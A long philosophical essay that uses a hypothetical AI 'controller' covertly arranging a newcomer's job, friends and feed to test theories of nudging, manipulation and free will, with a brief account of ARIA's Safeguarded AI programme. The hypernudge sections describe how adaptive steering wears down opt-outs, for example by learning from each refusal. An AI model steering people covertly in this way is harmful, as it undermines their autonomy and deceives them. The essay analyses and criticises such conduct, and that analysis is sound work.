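In early 2024 the idea was gaining support. Lakin was preparing for one workshop on the concept of boundaries and planning another on the mathematics. The British government was funding Dalrymple's wider safety plan with roughly £50 million over three years through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's programme, Safeguarded AI, originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

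The programme has since moved away from that aim. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous twelve months was more capable than he expected. He had concluded that a dedicated machine-learning team was worth much less, because many of the abilities it would have developed were likely to arrive soon anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. That also makes Dalrymple's ban on superhuman systems talking to people look less realistic than when he proposed it.

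Dalrymple is now the programme's technical adviser. In May the new director, Ammann, published a thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which moves £18 million into tools for proving that software is correct. Ammann now judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. The thesis does not mention boundaries around people. It proposes ways for the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks and for others to combine their preferences, so it returns to asking people what they want. The best-funded project connected with the idea of boundaries is therefore now working on something else. ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly, and gives no sign that anyone had found a flaw in the idea.

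In July 2025, the alignment researcher Eric Neyman also proposed a night watchman, in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He learned only afterwards that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had been considering something very similar in 2022. Neyman's watchman protects countries more than individuals. It prevents invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences, and leaves one-off murders to the police. It also blocks "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion, but not the quiet arrangement of people's circumstances. A commenter pointed out that one country could still use a superintelligence to disrupt another's culture. The commenter thought the watchman could try to prevent this, but that separating legitimate from illegitimate influence would be harder than recognising an invasion,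 and a slightly wrong answer might become permanent.

Critch has continued to work on why anyone would respect boundaries. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) builds on Thomas Schelling's observation that people can often coordinate without talking. Two friends who have to meet in Paris and can't contact each other will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch asks how intelligent beings from very different civilisations would answer the question "Is stealing good or bad?" if all of them were trying to give the same answer, and argues that they would say "bad". There is a short argument for "bad", which is that any group with plans and resources needs stable expectations about who controls what, while the arguments for "good" are contrived. Everyone can see this difference and can expect the others to see it too.

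Critch defines stealing as violating someone's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about control and possession. Nora's controller takes nothing that belongs to her, and her life may well have become more predictable. Critch also distinguishes recognising a norm from following it, so an AI could give the expected answer about stealing and steal anyway. One reader thought cooperation obviously makes sense between beings whose power differs by a few orders of magnitude, but doubted that such norms would restrain something vastly stronger. This doubt is most serious for AI that is far more capable than people, which is the kind of AI that boundaries are supposed to protect them from.

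## The view that arranging choices is acceptable when people can opt out

Nora's controller could defend the last two years by arguing that she was always free to say no. She could have turned down the job, closed the feed or gone to a different café. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, built a theory of policy on a similar defence. In their theory, a planner, meaning anyone who designs rules, forms or menus for other people, steers them towards choices that will make them better off. This is paternalistic, but it is also libertarian because people remain free to choose something else.

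Sunstein and Thaler's main example is again the cafeteria director, who has noticed that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put first the dishes she thinks will leave customers best off, order the dishes at random, try to make everyone as obese as possible, or give people what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would defend the random or the fattening order. The last option is more appealing, but it is impossible if the order changes what people choose, because their true preferences then "do not formally exist". So they think the director should put the fruit before the cake, since customers who want cake can still get it by walking a little further.

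This defence has three premises: some arrangement is unavoidable, people can easily choose otherwise, and the arrangement serves them by their own standards. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), Thaler and Sunstein meant to measure people's welfare "as objectively as possible". *Nudge* (2008), the book that made the theory famous, changed the standard to whether people are better off "as judged by themselves".

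### Having an arrangement and aiming at a result

Just as a cafeteria has to put its dishes in some order, an employer has to decide what happens to new staff who never return the pension form. Thaler and Sunstein point out that no law of nature sets these employees' savings at zero. They conclude that the anti-paternalist position is incoherent.

That conclusion relies on two different meanings of "paternalism". Thaler and Sunstein define a paternalistic policy by its goal, which is to influence people's choices to make them better off. But when they argue that paternalism is unavoidable, they mean only that any arrangement will affect what people choose. Someone can arrange choices without having that goal. A director who shuffles the dishes every morning affects what people choose for lunch without steering them towards anything. Likewise, the two-button app has to show Nora something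 after each press, but it steers her only if a controller decides when the stars appear.

Sunstein and Thaler could reply that a director who knows how the order of dishes affects people's choices, and shuffles the dishes anyway, has accepted worse lunches. That seems right. Random pension enrolment would be perverse, since half the new staff could miss their employer's matching contributions for no reason. But this reply defends steering by the good it does, which a planner has to show case by case. Sunstein takes a similar view in his later book *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), where he dismisses objections to choice architecture as such as pointless but accepts that a particular nudge can still be wrong.

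Someone also chose the existing arrangement, perhaps for bad reasons, so keeping it is a weaker alternative than it looks. Thaler and Sunstein say that a starting point often looks neutral only because it seems so natural that people overlook its effects. Still, the existing arrangement doesn't change in response to what Nora did yesterday.

People can also choose their own arrangement. Sunstein and Thaler describe a cafeteria with two lines, one of which makes unhealthy food less accessible, so that diners decide for themselves whether they want help. They also describe Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to try it, employees who joined went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 11.6% in a little over two years. A planner could instead set no default and make everyone choose. Sunstein and Thaler object that some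 people would rather not choose, so forcing them to is also paternalistic. They add that someone still has to decide which options to offer. Self-chosen arrangements therefore reduce the planner's role without ending it, since the cafeteria director still sets up both lines.

Much of what Nora's controller does is avoidable. An employer running a pension plan has to decide what happens to people who do nothing, but nobody has to decide who sits next to Nora in the café. The legal scholar Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, borrows the example of someone who takes the last seat at a bar, so that the next customer has to stand. Liberals see nothing wrong with that, but they might if the person took the seat so that Nora would have to stand beside a particular stranger. The philosopher Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, similarly counts only intentional influences as nudges. Accidental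 features of a room can sway people as much as designed ones, but in Saghai's view only other agents can infringe someone's freedom of choice.

### What a free exit costs

Sunstein and Thaler accept that the burden of opting out is a matter of degree. A seat-belt law with a large fine is not libertarian, even though a determined driver can pay the fine, but it gets closer to being libertarian as the expected fine approaches zero. They are willing to consider moving the desserts to another part of the room, or making employees wait before they can leave a savings plan. They also say that a planner who is especially confident about what is good for people would be willing to impose real burdens on those who disagree, which is a worrying rule if the controller is always confident.

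Opting out takes attention, as well as any travel or money. Sunstein and Thaler's university made a tax saving on parking automatic. They suspect that if staff had needed to return a form to get it, many professors, probably including themselves, would still not have done so. People can stay with a bad default even when leaving it takes almost no effort. This is partly why defaults are powerful. Automatic enrolment raised initial membership of one pension plan from 49% to 86%, although employees were free to join or stay out under both systems.

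Saghai therefore thinks that keeping every option available is not enough to preserve freedom of choice. People must also be able to resist the influence with little effort if they don't want what it pushes them towards. They must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from going along with it, and nothing about the influence or their circumstances may seriously weaken those abilities. Things that commonly weaken them include time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction, perceived authority and having too much to think about.

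Saghai uses the term "behavioural prod" for an influence that works on quick, shallow thinking and leaves all the options in place, but is hard to resist. One example is a television drug advertisement in which a monotonous voice lists the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. The viewer has the information, but the pictures make it hard to take in.

By this standard, Nora's controller nudges her when it puts a product at eye level. It probably prods her when it times a job offer to arrive just after her rent goes up. She is as free to refuse the offer as she would have been a month earlier, but she is now worried about money and has less time to think.

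People can sometimes resist an influence without noticing it. De Marco and Douglas defend this claim in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, and Saghai (2013) also allows, in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, that habits can protect people without conscious thought. For example, someone who never eats dessert can pass up a cake placed at the front without working out why it is there.

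But a newcomer like Nora has few such habits. Saghai's test is whether she could easily resist an influence if she didn't want the result, which is unclear if she had no view beforehand. Saghai first concluded that influences which create a preference from nothing are not nudges, but later said only that they may or may not be easy to resist. When Nora arrived, she had no opinion about the city's cafés, employers or people, so her freedom to refuse protected her least while the controller was forming her tastes.

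Wertheimer (2013), in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, doubts that the distinction does much to separate permissible from impermissible influences. Saghai never meant it to settle that question alone. Saghai thinks some choices, such as certain decisions about reproduction and the end of life, matter so much to a self-determined life that even an easily resisted nudge may be too much. Saghai also thinks public authorities may control trivial choices more firmly than a nudge would. Nora's choices about her job and friendships seem much closer to those that deserve strong protection than to her choice of dessert.

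### Whose judgement the arrangement serves

Sunstein and Thaler's premises are also in tension with each other. They argue that the director can't give customers what they want, because customers have no settled preference between fruit and cake. Yet their argument also requires customers to have some standard of their own by which fruit makes them better off.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine the usual way of finding such a standard, which they call "preference purification". The planner works out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, and treats any other choice as a mistake. Infante and colleagues argue that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person, whose wishes ordinary psychology distorts.

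Infante and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who had to choose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and then considered selling it valued it at $7.12. In both cases a student went home with either a mug or some money, so the difference looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

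They then imagine Joe, an ordinary man who takes the fruit or the cake, whichever is more prominent. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he makes no error in reasoning if he takes it. In that case Joe has no hidden preference for the director to discover, and her choice of order partly creates the preference she claims to serve.

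Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the objection has limits. Some energy companies sell the same product at different prices, and a customer who picks a more expensive tariff because the pricing is confusing has made a mistake by almost any standard. A planner who helps that customer find the cheaper tariff isn't inventing a preference. Many people also say they want to smoke less or save more, and helping them do so seems to respect their judgement. The objection applies best to choices where a person could reasonably go either way, which probably include many that shape a life, such as where to live and whom to know.

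Thaler and Sunstein anticipated part of the problem. They suggest that a planner who can't measure welfare directly might copy what most people would choose, but they admit that this is circular if the default determines what most people choose. They also suggest picking the default that the fewest people leave, but their evidence on car insurance shows why this is unreliable. New Jersey gave drivers a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue by default, and about 20% paid to get the full right. Pennsylvania started drivers with the full right and a higher premium, and about 25% gave up that right. Thaler and Sunstein see no reason to think that drivers in the two states wanted different things. At least three-quarters of drivers in each state kept the default, so each state could have claimed that its drivers approved.

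*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification without assuming a rational agent inside each person. The defence relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This helps with the charge of bad psychology. It is less clear that it helps the cafeteria director, because Joe could make his preferences consistent by always choosing fruit or by always choosing cake. Sunstein has since accepted, in a reply to Sugden, that the "as judged by themselves" standard sometimes doesn't give a single answer, because people would be content with either result or because the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

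Nora's approval of her new life is therefore weak evidence that the controller served her. She might have approved just as warmly of a different job and different friends if the controller had arranged those instead. Her life may well be better than it would have been, but if she would have approved of several arrangements, her approval can't be what entitled the controller to choose this one.

### Whether to trust the planner

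Even if people have settled preferences, the planner may not know or care about them. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell argued that a planner who can't avoid influencing people could try to help them choose more rationally, instead of deciding where they should end up. The economist Edward Glaeser pointed out that officials also make mistakes, and have less reason to correct them than people deciding about their own lives. He added that a company trying to influence choices may find it cheaper to persuade a few officials than millions of consumers. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman focused on what the planner would have to know. People differ in their preferences and biases, their biases can offset each other, and many people already have ways of keeping themselves in check. Correcting one bias can therefore leave someone worse off.

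A far more capable AI might know much more about Nora than any official could, which would somewhat weaken the objection about knowledge, at least where she has a settled preference. But the objection about motives would become more serious, because an AI that understood her well enough to help her could also steer her very effectively towards something else.

Sunstein and Thaler agree that the risks of government mistakes and overreach are real and sometimes serious. They reply that governments still have to set starting points, and that bad plans do less harm when people can reject them. Competition also restrains some planners, since a cafeteria that serves healthy but terrible food will lose customers, though they note that school and dormitory cafeterias often have some monopoly power. Their answer to distrust thus relies mainly on the freedom to opt out, and it is weaker when opting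 out is difficult.

*Nudge* adds a publicity condition, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public to its own citizens. This would rule out a scheme that officials could never admit to, but it doesn't require them to tell people about the scheme at the moment of choice. The condition is also a rule for governments, and Nora's controller may be a company.

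Yeung considers a fuller form of disclosure, in which a sign at the cafeteria door explains that the healthier food is more prominent because many customers find it hard to choose healthily. Customers who objected could eat elsewhere, although Yeung expects the sign to weaken the nudge. Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, cites several experiments in which nudges still worked when people knew about them, so disclosure may weaken nudges less than Yeung expects.

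Yeung then imagines a social network that tells users in its terms that its feed encourages them to favour the network's preferred political candidates. A user who read this and stayed might count as having consented. But few people read such terms, and Yeung cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year. Two further questions are whether disclosed steering is still manipulation and who could hold the planner to account.

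### Arrangements that respond to every refusal

Most of the arrangements described so far are fixed. Yeung uses the word "hypernudge" for a data-driven arrangement that is personal to each user and readjusts as they act. A speed hump is the same for everyone and does nothing after a car has passed. If a driver ignores an instruction from Google Maps, the app suggests a new route from the car's current position. A hypernudge learns from the person's behavior and from population-wide trends, and it sends data back to the designer, who can use it elsewhere.

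Arrangements tailored to each person have advantages. A speed hump slows down ambulances along with everyone else, and automatic pension enrolment can hurt employees who badly need the cash now. Tailored arrangements might avoid both problems. Constant readjustment isn't wrong in itself, either. When a driver types a destination into Google Maps, each new suggestion helps her get where she said she wanted to go. It would be different if the app had chosen the destination and kept finding new routes to it however often she turned away.

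Mills defines hypernudges as systems of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback. For Mills, they differ from ordinary nudges mainly in that they "follow" people. When someone declines to register as an organ donor while getting a driving licence, that nudge ends, and no official follows up to ask whether they would donate only their kidneys. With a hypernudge, a refusal leads to another suggestion, possibly a better one.

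Suppose Nora's controller wants her to join a certain club, and she would refuse any one invitation with probability 0.9, so each seems easy to resist. If the controller finds twenty different ways to invite her and her responses are independent, the chance that she refuses them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Each invitation could pass Saghai's test on its own, and she would still very probably join.

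Real refusals are not independent. If Nora hates clubs, she may refuse the twentieth invitation for the same reason as the first, and in the extreme case her chance of refusing them all would stay at 90%. A campaign that keeps repeating the same invitation might come close to that. But a system that learns from each refusal can avoid whatever put her off. It might stop mentioning the club and introduce her to a member, or wait for a weekend when she is lonely. Opting out therefore helps the controller design the next attempt.

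Some researchers have proposed giving users control over the arrangement itself, for example by letting them decide how much a post's age or popularity counts in their feed. Mills sees some value in this but doubts that it would make the system understandable. A user can give "similar to what you liked before" a weight of 25% without knowing how the company measures similarity. If a feed uses a hundred variables and users can adjust five, the company still sets the other ninety-five and chooses which five to offer.

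Mills cites the philosopher Marjolein Lanzing's point that people can't opt out of a hypernudge without giving up the whole service. Turning off Google Maps is a minor inconvenience for a driver on a familiar road, but leaving a social network can mean losing touch with friends, which is a lot to give up to avoid a suggestion about what to read. Such a suggestion is hardly "easy and cheap to avoid", a condition that Thaler and Sunstein kept in the 2021 edition of their book.

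The opt-out defence works for a system like this only if a refusal stays in force and the exit leads somewhere the controller hasn't arranged for the same purpose. Nora's controller arranges her shops, feed, job offers and the company she keeps. If she stops using the feed, her friends can still bring her the same suggestions. She could leave the city, but the controller may also decide which flats and jobs elsewhere she hears about.

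## The view that hidden steering wrongs a person by going around their reasoning

Someone who arranges another person's options, and the ways out of them, may never have to tell that person what to do. In Book II of *Emile* (1762), a treatise on the education of an imaginary pupil, Jean-Jacques Rousseau advises tutors to let the pupil believe he is in charge while they really are. The tutor already controls the child's work, play, pleasure and pain, so he doesn't need to give orders. The child should do only what he wants, but he should want only what the tutor wants him to do. Rousseau writes approvingly that "there is no subjection so complete as that which preserves the forms of freedom".

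Rousseau describes trying something similar on a spoilt boy he looked after for a few weeks. The boy kept demanding walks at inconvenient times, so one day Rousseau refused to go and let him leave the house alone. Rousseau had planned the outing with the boy's father. Neighbours commented on the boy in the street, and other children teased him. A friend of Rousseau's, whom the boy didn't know, followed him, made him see how foolish he had been and brought him home ashamed. The boy never again threatened to go out without his tutor.

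Rousseau defends the method partly because it gives the tutor information. A child who lives under orders studies his rulers' weaknesses and learns to hide things from them, whereas one who feels free hides nothing, so the tutor can study him at leisure. A controller who is not allowed to read minds has the same reason to make people feel free, because their actions will then show what they want.

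The psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined a community run on similar lines in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). Its founder, Frazier, has children trained in self-control from an early age. In one exercise, each child gets a lollipop dipped in powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show, and may eat it later in the day only if it is untouched. As adults, the members do what they want, which is also what suits the community. Frazier is proud that they follow the community's code more closely than people ever followed the old rules and still feel free.

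The philosopher Robert Kane calls this "covert nonconstraining control". Constraining control, such as a locked door or a threat, stops people from doing what they want. Nonconstraining control shapes what people want, so it frustrates nobody, and it is covert if they don't know their wants have been shaped. Kane objects that the members of Walden Two can have whatever they want only because someone trained them to want what they can have. In his view they lack "ultimate responsibility", which requires a person to be at least partly the source of their own purposes.

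Kane's term fits some of what happens to Nora better than the rest. The controller of the two-button app used her existing habits without changing them. Her friendships and tastes are closer to those in Walden Two, because the controller helped form them after she arrived.

### The same letter from three employers

Kane was writing about free will. Philosophers who study everyday manipulation ask more narrowly what makes a particular influence on a particular choice wrong. Their answers conflict when applied to an ordinary pension default.

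Suppose three firms would each send Nora the same letter on her first day. It tells her that 5% of her pay will go into a certain pension fund unless she returns the enclosed form. She means to think about it, never does, and stays in the plan. The firms differ only in why they set things up this way:

- The paternalist firm's director thinks staff save too little, and chose automatic enrolment because it gets the most people into the plan.
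- The neutral firm's director had to put something on the form, copied a template, and hopes that anyone with a better use for the money will leave.
- The commission firm's director gets a secret payment for every member, and counts on staff to assume that the firm chose the fund on its merits.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010), in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, distinguish freedom, which concerns the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, which concerns how far a person controls their own evaluations and deliberation. In passages reproduced in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), they say that an employer who sets up a voluntary plan gives staff a new option, while a default may push staff towards one option without persuading them of anything. The default barely affects their freedom, but their actions then reflect the employer's tactics as well as their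 own judgement.

By this standard the paternalist firm reduces Nora's autonomy. The neutral firm's letter affects her just as much, but Hausman and Welch think calculated shaping is different because it "imposes the will of one agent on another". They accept that shaping is permissible where nobody can avoid it. But the paternalist firm could have avoided it by making every employee choose. Hausman and Welch say that requiring a choice counteracts people's failings without pushing them either way.

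They also think steering can be worse than open compulsion. If subliminal television messages really could make people brush their teeth, such messages might threaten liberty more than a seat-belt law does, because a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has still made a decision. Gingerich (2015) quotes their stronger statement that attempts to undermine someone's control over their deliberation are "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion".

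T. M. Wilkinson, whose article *Nudging and Manipulation* appeared in 2013, puts more weight on what the nudger intends. In a London School of Economics blog post, Wilkinson considers employers who recognise that some staff have good reasons not to save and who want those people to opt out. Such employers are not trying to control anyone, so the neutral firm does not manipulate Nora, though the paternalist firm might. A planner who intends to try nudging first and regulate if it fails clearly wants a particular result.

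For Wilkinson, manipulation also requires a manipulative method, and nobody has a complete list of such methods. Wilkinson's water bill in New Zealand shows how much water an average family uses. Some households may cut back to conform. Wilkinson saw the figure, looked for a leak and fixed it, which is ordinary reasoning from evidence. The same bill might therefore manipulate households that cut back to conform, while only informing those that reason from it as Wilkinson did.

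Wilkinson thinks a person's agreement to being steered can remove the wrong entirely. Wilkinson took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have been glad to be enrolled automatically. Nora is glad about her new life only afterwards, which seems a weaker kind of agreement.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand their own decision. Susser et al. think a nutrition label doesn't manipulate anyone, while putting healthy food at eye level plausibly does.

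The paternalist firm's letter sets out the default, and Nora could work out in a minute that she is still in the plan because she never returned the form. So on this account the firm probably doesn't manipulate her. The commission firm does, because she has no easy way to discover the payment. (Whether people respond less to a default once they know about it is a separate, empirical question.)

This definition fits Nora's wider situation, in which the controller hides nearly everything, but as a general account it has trouble with tactics that people notice. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples of manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation. That explanation seems strained when a teenager openly nags for a new phone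 and gets it.

Robert Noggle defined manipulative action in 1996 as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals the manipulator thinks they should meet. Iago does this to Othello by making him jealous without cause. In a 2025 book, Noggle extended the idea to cover pressure. He now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. A parent who gives in to nagging makes the second kind of mistake.

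Noggle's account condemns the commission firm because its director wants Nora to believe something false. The paternalist director thinks that staff who stay in the plan are right to stay. Nora was inattentive before the letter came, and the letter need not mislead her, so the account does not condemn the paternalist firm. It would if that firm made the form forty pages long, expecting people to decide to leave and then give up.

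Klenk (2024) argues in *Rethinking Manipulation* that manipulators share indifference rather than a bad intention. They choose a method for its effect, regardless of whether it shows the other person any reasons. Under the test in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, an influencer manipulates if they would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed reasons. Someone who wanted to persuade Nora would have chosen a different method in that case. The paternalist director chose the default because it fills the plan, and would have chosen it whether or not it helped anyone think about saving. So the paternalist firm manipulates Nora, even though its letter is honest and the saving is good for her.

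| Account | Paternalist firm | Neutral firm | Commission firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman and Welch | Reduces her autonomy | Affects her choice without imposing a will on her | Reduces her autonomy, and misleads her |
| Wilkinson | Manipulates her if the method is manipulative and she hasn't agreed | Doesn't manipulate her | Manipulates her |
| Susser and colleagues | Probably doesn't manipulate her | Doesn't manipulate her | Manipulates her |
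| Noggle | Probably doesn't manipulate her | Doesn't manipulate her | Manipulates her |
| Klenk | Manipulates her | Doesn't manipulate her | Manipulates her |

The disagreement is only about the paternalist firm, whose steering is also the most like a standard nudge. The same disagreement would apply to a controller who sincerely wanted Nora to flourish.

Klenk accepts that lovers often manipulate each other harmlessly and that parents manipulate small children, but thinks manipulating children becomes less acceptable as they grow more able to respond to reasons. By that standard, Rousseau's method might be fine for a toddler and wrong for a fifteen-year-old. Klenk's account covers many ordinary acts, and could include wearing a suit to an interview because it works, without caring whether it tells the interviewer anything relevant. Klenk says that keeping the category from being too broad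 is still a challenge.

### Changing the person or changing the situation

Much of Nora's steering involves no letter or other message, and some philosophers would not call it manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example of Joel Rudinow's, in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in on those grounds. The man has deceived the officer but not the psychiatrist, who does what he wanted despite having no false beliefs and reasoning well.

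The political scientist William Riker described this second kind of influence as "structuring the world so you can win". The philosopher Claudia Mills prefers to use the word "manipulation" only for some cases in which one person alters another's inner outlook, and not for changes to the external facts of the choice. On her usage, an employer who pays Nora extra for weekend shifts isn't manipulating her, though the scheme may be wrong for other reasons.

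Mills's line resembles a personal boundary and has a similar weakness. Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. He only moves an object, but he does so to work on Othello's mind. A man who threatens to end a friendship unless he gets his way changes the external facts, because his friend can no longer refuse him and keep the friendship. Yet he seems to interfere with his friend's feelings at least as directly as Iago does with Othello's. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers still lack a good account of the difference, or of why it should matter morally.

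### Whether steering goes around anyone's reasoning

Neil Levy has argued that critics of nudging misdescribe what nudges do. He began by defending a narrow class, "nudges to reason", which are meant to make people more receptive to evidence. *Autonomy, nudging and post-truth politics* summarises his argument that these respect autonomy, and replies that he fails to show it. Making someone receptive to good evidence seems different from letting them judge for themselves whom to listen to, though it is hard to object strongly if the evidence is good.

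Levy later argued more broadly, in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink: Nudging Is Giving Reasons* (2019), that nudges give people reasons. A default often works as a recommendation. An employee who stays in the plan may be thinking, without putting it into words, that the firm has looked into pensions and she hasn't. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90% survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, hints that she thinks the operation is worth having. People who respond to these hints are using evidence about what better-informed people think, which is part of reasoning. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine similarly argues that critics and defenders of nudging share a mistaken view of the mind.

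Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* describes a nudge as a feature of the environment that lets someone use a particular rule of thumb, and the nudged action as the result of using it. On this account, whether the environment has undermined the person's reasoning depends largely on whether the rule is sensible to use there. "Follow the advice of people who know more" is sensible at the paternalist firm, but it misleads Nora at the commission firm because the recommendation she infers is not sincere.

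Levy's argument is convincing for many defaults, and it raises a bigger problem for the idea that steering goes around reasoning. Most of what Nora's controller does gives her reasons. Extra pay is a reason to work at weekends, a friend's membership is a reason to join a club, and a rent rise gives her more reason to accept a job offer. The controller chose these facts, but Nora weighs them correctly, so nothing has bypassed her judgement.

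Sarah Buss makes a related argument about autonomy. According to the encyclopedia, she says that manipulation usually depends on the target making their own choice, so taking that choice away can't be what makes it wrong. She adds that manipulation and deception are common and often harmless, with courtship as her main example. One reply is that false beliefs also reduce a person's autonomy, by making them less able to get what they want. That reply applies to the commission firm but not to a controller who keeps all of Nora's beliefs true.

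Massimo Renzo's account works better here. He argues that manipulators interfere with a person's efforts to respond to that person's reasons, and so make the person's deliberation serve the manipulators' ends. This violates Kant's rule against using a person merely as a means, and does so in an especially complete way, because the manipulator uses the person's capacity to act for reasons. Renzo applies this to benevolent manipulators too, since they impose happiness as a goal instead of leaving the person free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

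Renzo still requires the target to fall short, either by doing what they have no good reason to do or by acting for the wrong reason. If Nora takes a good job because it is a good job, she hasn't fallen short. Moti Gorin gives a harder case, in which a politician offers voters sound arguments because she has worked out that they win elections, and would drop them if something else worked better. The voters reason well and reach a true conclusion. Many people still feel that she has manipulated them, and if they are right, the fault lies in her rather than in any effect on the voters' thinking.

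### What a controller adds to an accident

Outside influences shape everyone's desires. Parents, schools, neighbours and luck shaped Nora long before she moved, and the new city would have kept shaping her even without a controller. If an unplanned city had given her the same job and friends, she would have had nobody to complain about. So it isn't obvious what the controller has done to her that chance would not have done.

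Something was bound to influence Nora, but that alone doesn't excuse the controller, just as having to put cafeteria dishes in some order doesn't justify every order. In the encyclopedia's example, Jones is on a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival out of the door just as it closes, which makes the rival late for a job interview they both have. Jones's bump was wrong even though some bumping was inevitable. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* makes a similar point about governments, which take on responsibilities when they intentionally intervene in citizens' lives. But the rival would have been just as late if the crowd had pushed him out by accident, which raises the question of whether the two cases differ for the person affected.

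Two arguments from the debate about free will address this directly. Philosophers use them to test compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens.

Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills White for personal advantage, after deliberating in the way compatibilists usually think is enough for responsibility. In the first version, neuroscientists control his brain states as he thinks. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life and then left him alone. In the third, his household and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the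 next is relevant to his responsibility. If Pereboom is right, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible.

A personal boundary would divide this series in the middle, because the neuroscientists get past Plum's boundary, while the household and community reach him only through his senses, much as Rousseau's tutor reaches his pupil. Anyone who thinks that boundaries mark what matters morally has to say that programming Plum differs in some important way from raising him. If Pereboom is right, there is no such difference, at least in Plum's responsibility.

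Alfred Mele's zygote argument involves no interference with a living person. A goddess, Diana, lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, so she assembles a zygote, a fertilised egg, that she can predict will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. Ernie is thoughtful and self-controlled. Thirty years later he weighs his options, decides for good reasons, and does what Diana planned. The argument's premises are that Ernie isn't free and that his zygote differs in no important way from any other in a deterministic world. Its conclusion is that nobody in such a world would be free. Mele doesn't commit to this conclusion.

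Some compatibilists answer by accepting that Ernie is free. Michael McKenna recommends taking Pereboom's series in the opposite order. Plum seems responsible after a normal upbringing, or at least not clearly exempt from responsibility, and if no step makes a difference, the same is true when neuroscientists control him. This is quite plausible in the case of the upbringing but hard to believe in the case of the neuroscientists. For Nora, it would mean that her choices are her own and that she deserves credit for doing her job well. The controller may still have wronged her, since a fraud victim can be fully responsible for signing a contract without that excusing the fraudster.

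Other compatibilists look at how a person got their values. De Marco and Cyr's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* begins with a pair of Mele's examples. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had doubts about his cruelty, and he deliberately hardened himself until they went away. Sally was one of the kindest people alive until a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. Many people hold Chuck responsible and excuse Sally, although the two now have the same values, because Sally got hers in a way that bypassed her ability to evaluate them. A bypassing view like this fits well with a rule against crossing boundaries. It is little help in Nora's case, because she acquired her new tastes awake and gradually, by living with them.

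On another group of views, the other agent makes the difference, and Ernie is unfree because he is carrying out somebody's plan. The usual objection replaces Diana with a natural force, such as a bolt of lightning that happens to assemble exactly the same zygote. Ernie would then live the same life and have all the same thoughts, so it seems odd that he should be free in one case and not in the other. De Marco and Cyr treat such natural-force cases as the standard problem for manipulator-focused views, and add several new manipulation cases that challenge those views.

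The lightning case seems to show that a plan alone doesn't change how free Ernie is, but a plan could still make a difference to what other people have done to him. Daniel Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that A controls B only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Lightning has no wants, so it lacks something that a real controller would have. Nora's controller has a result in mind and adjusts her surroundings when she moves away from it.

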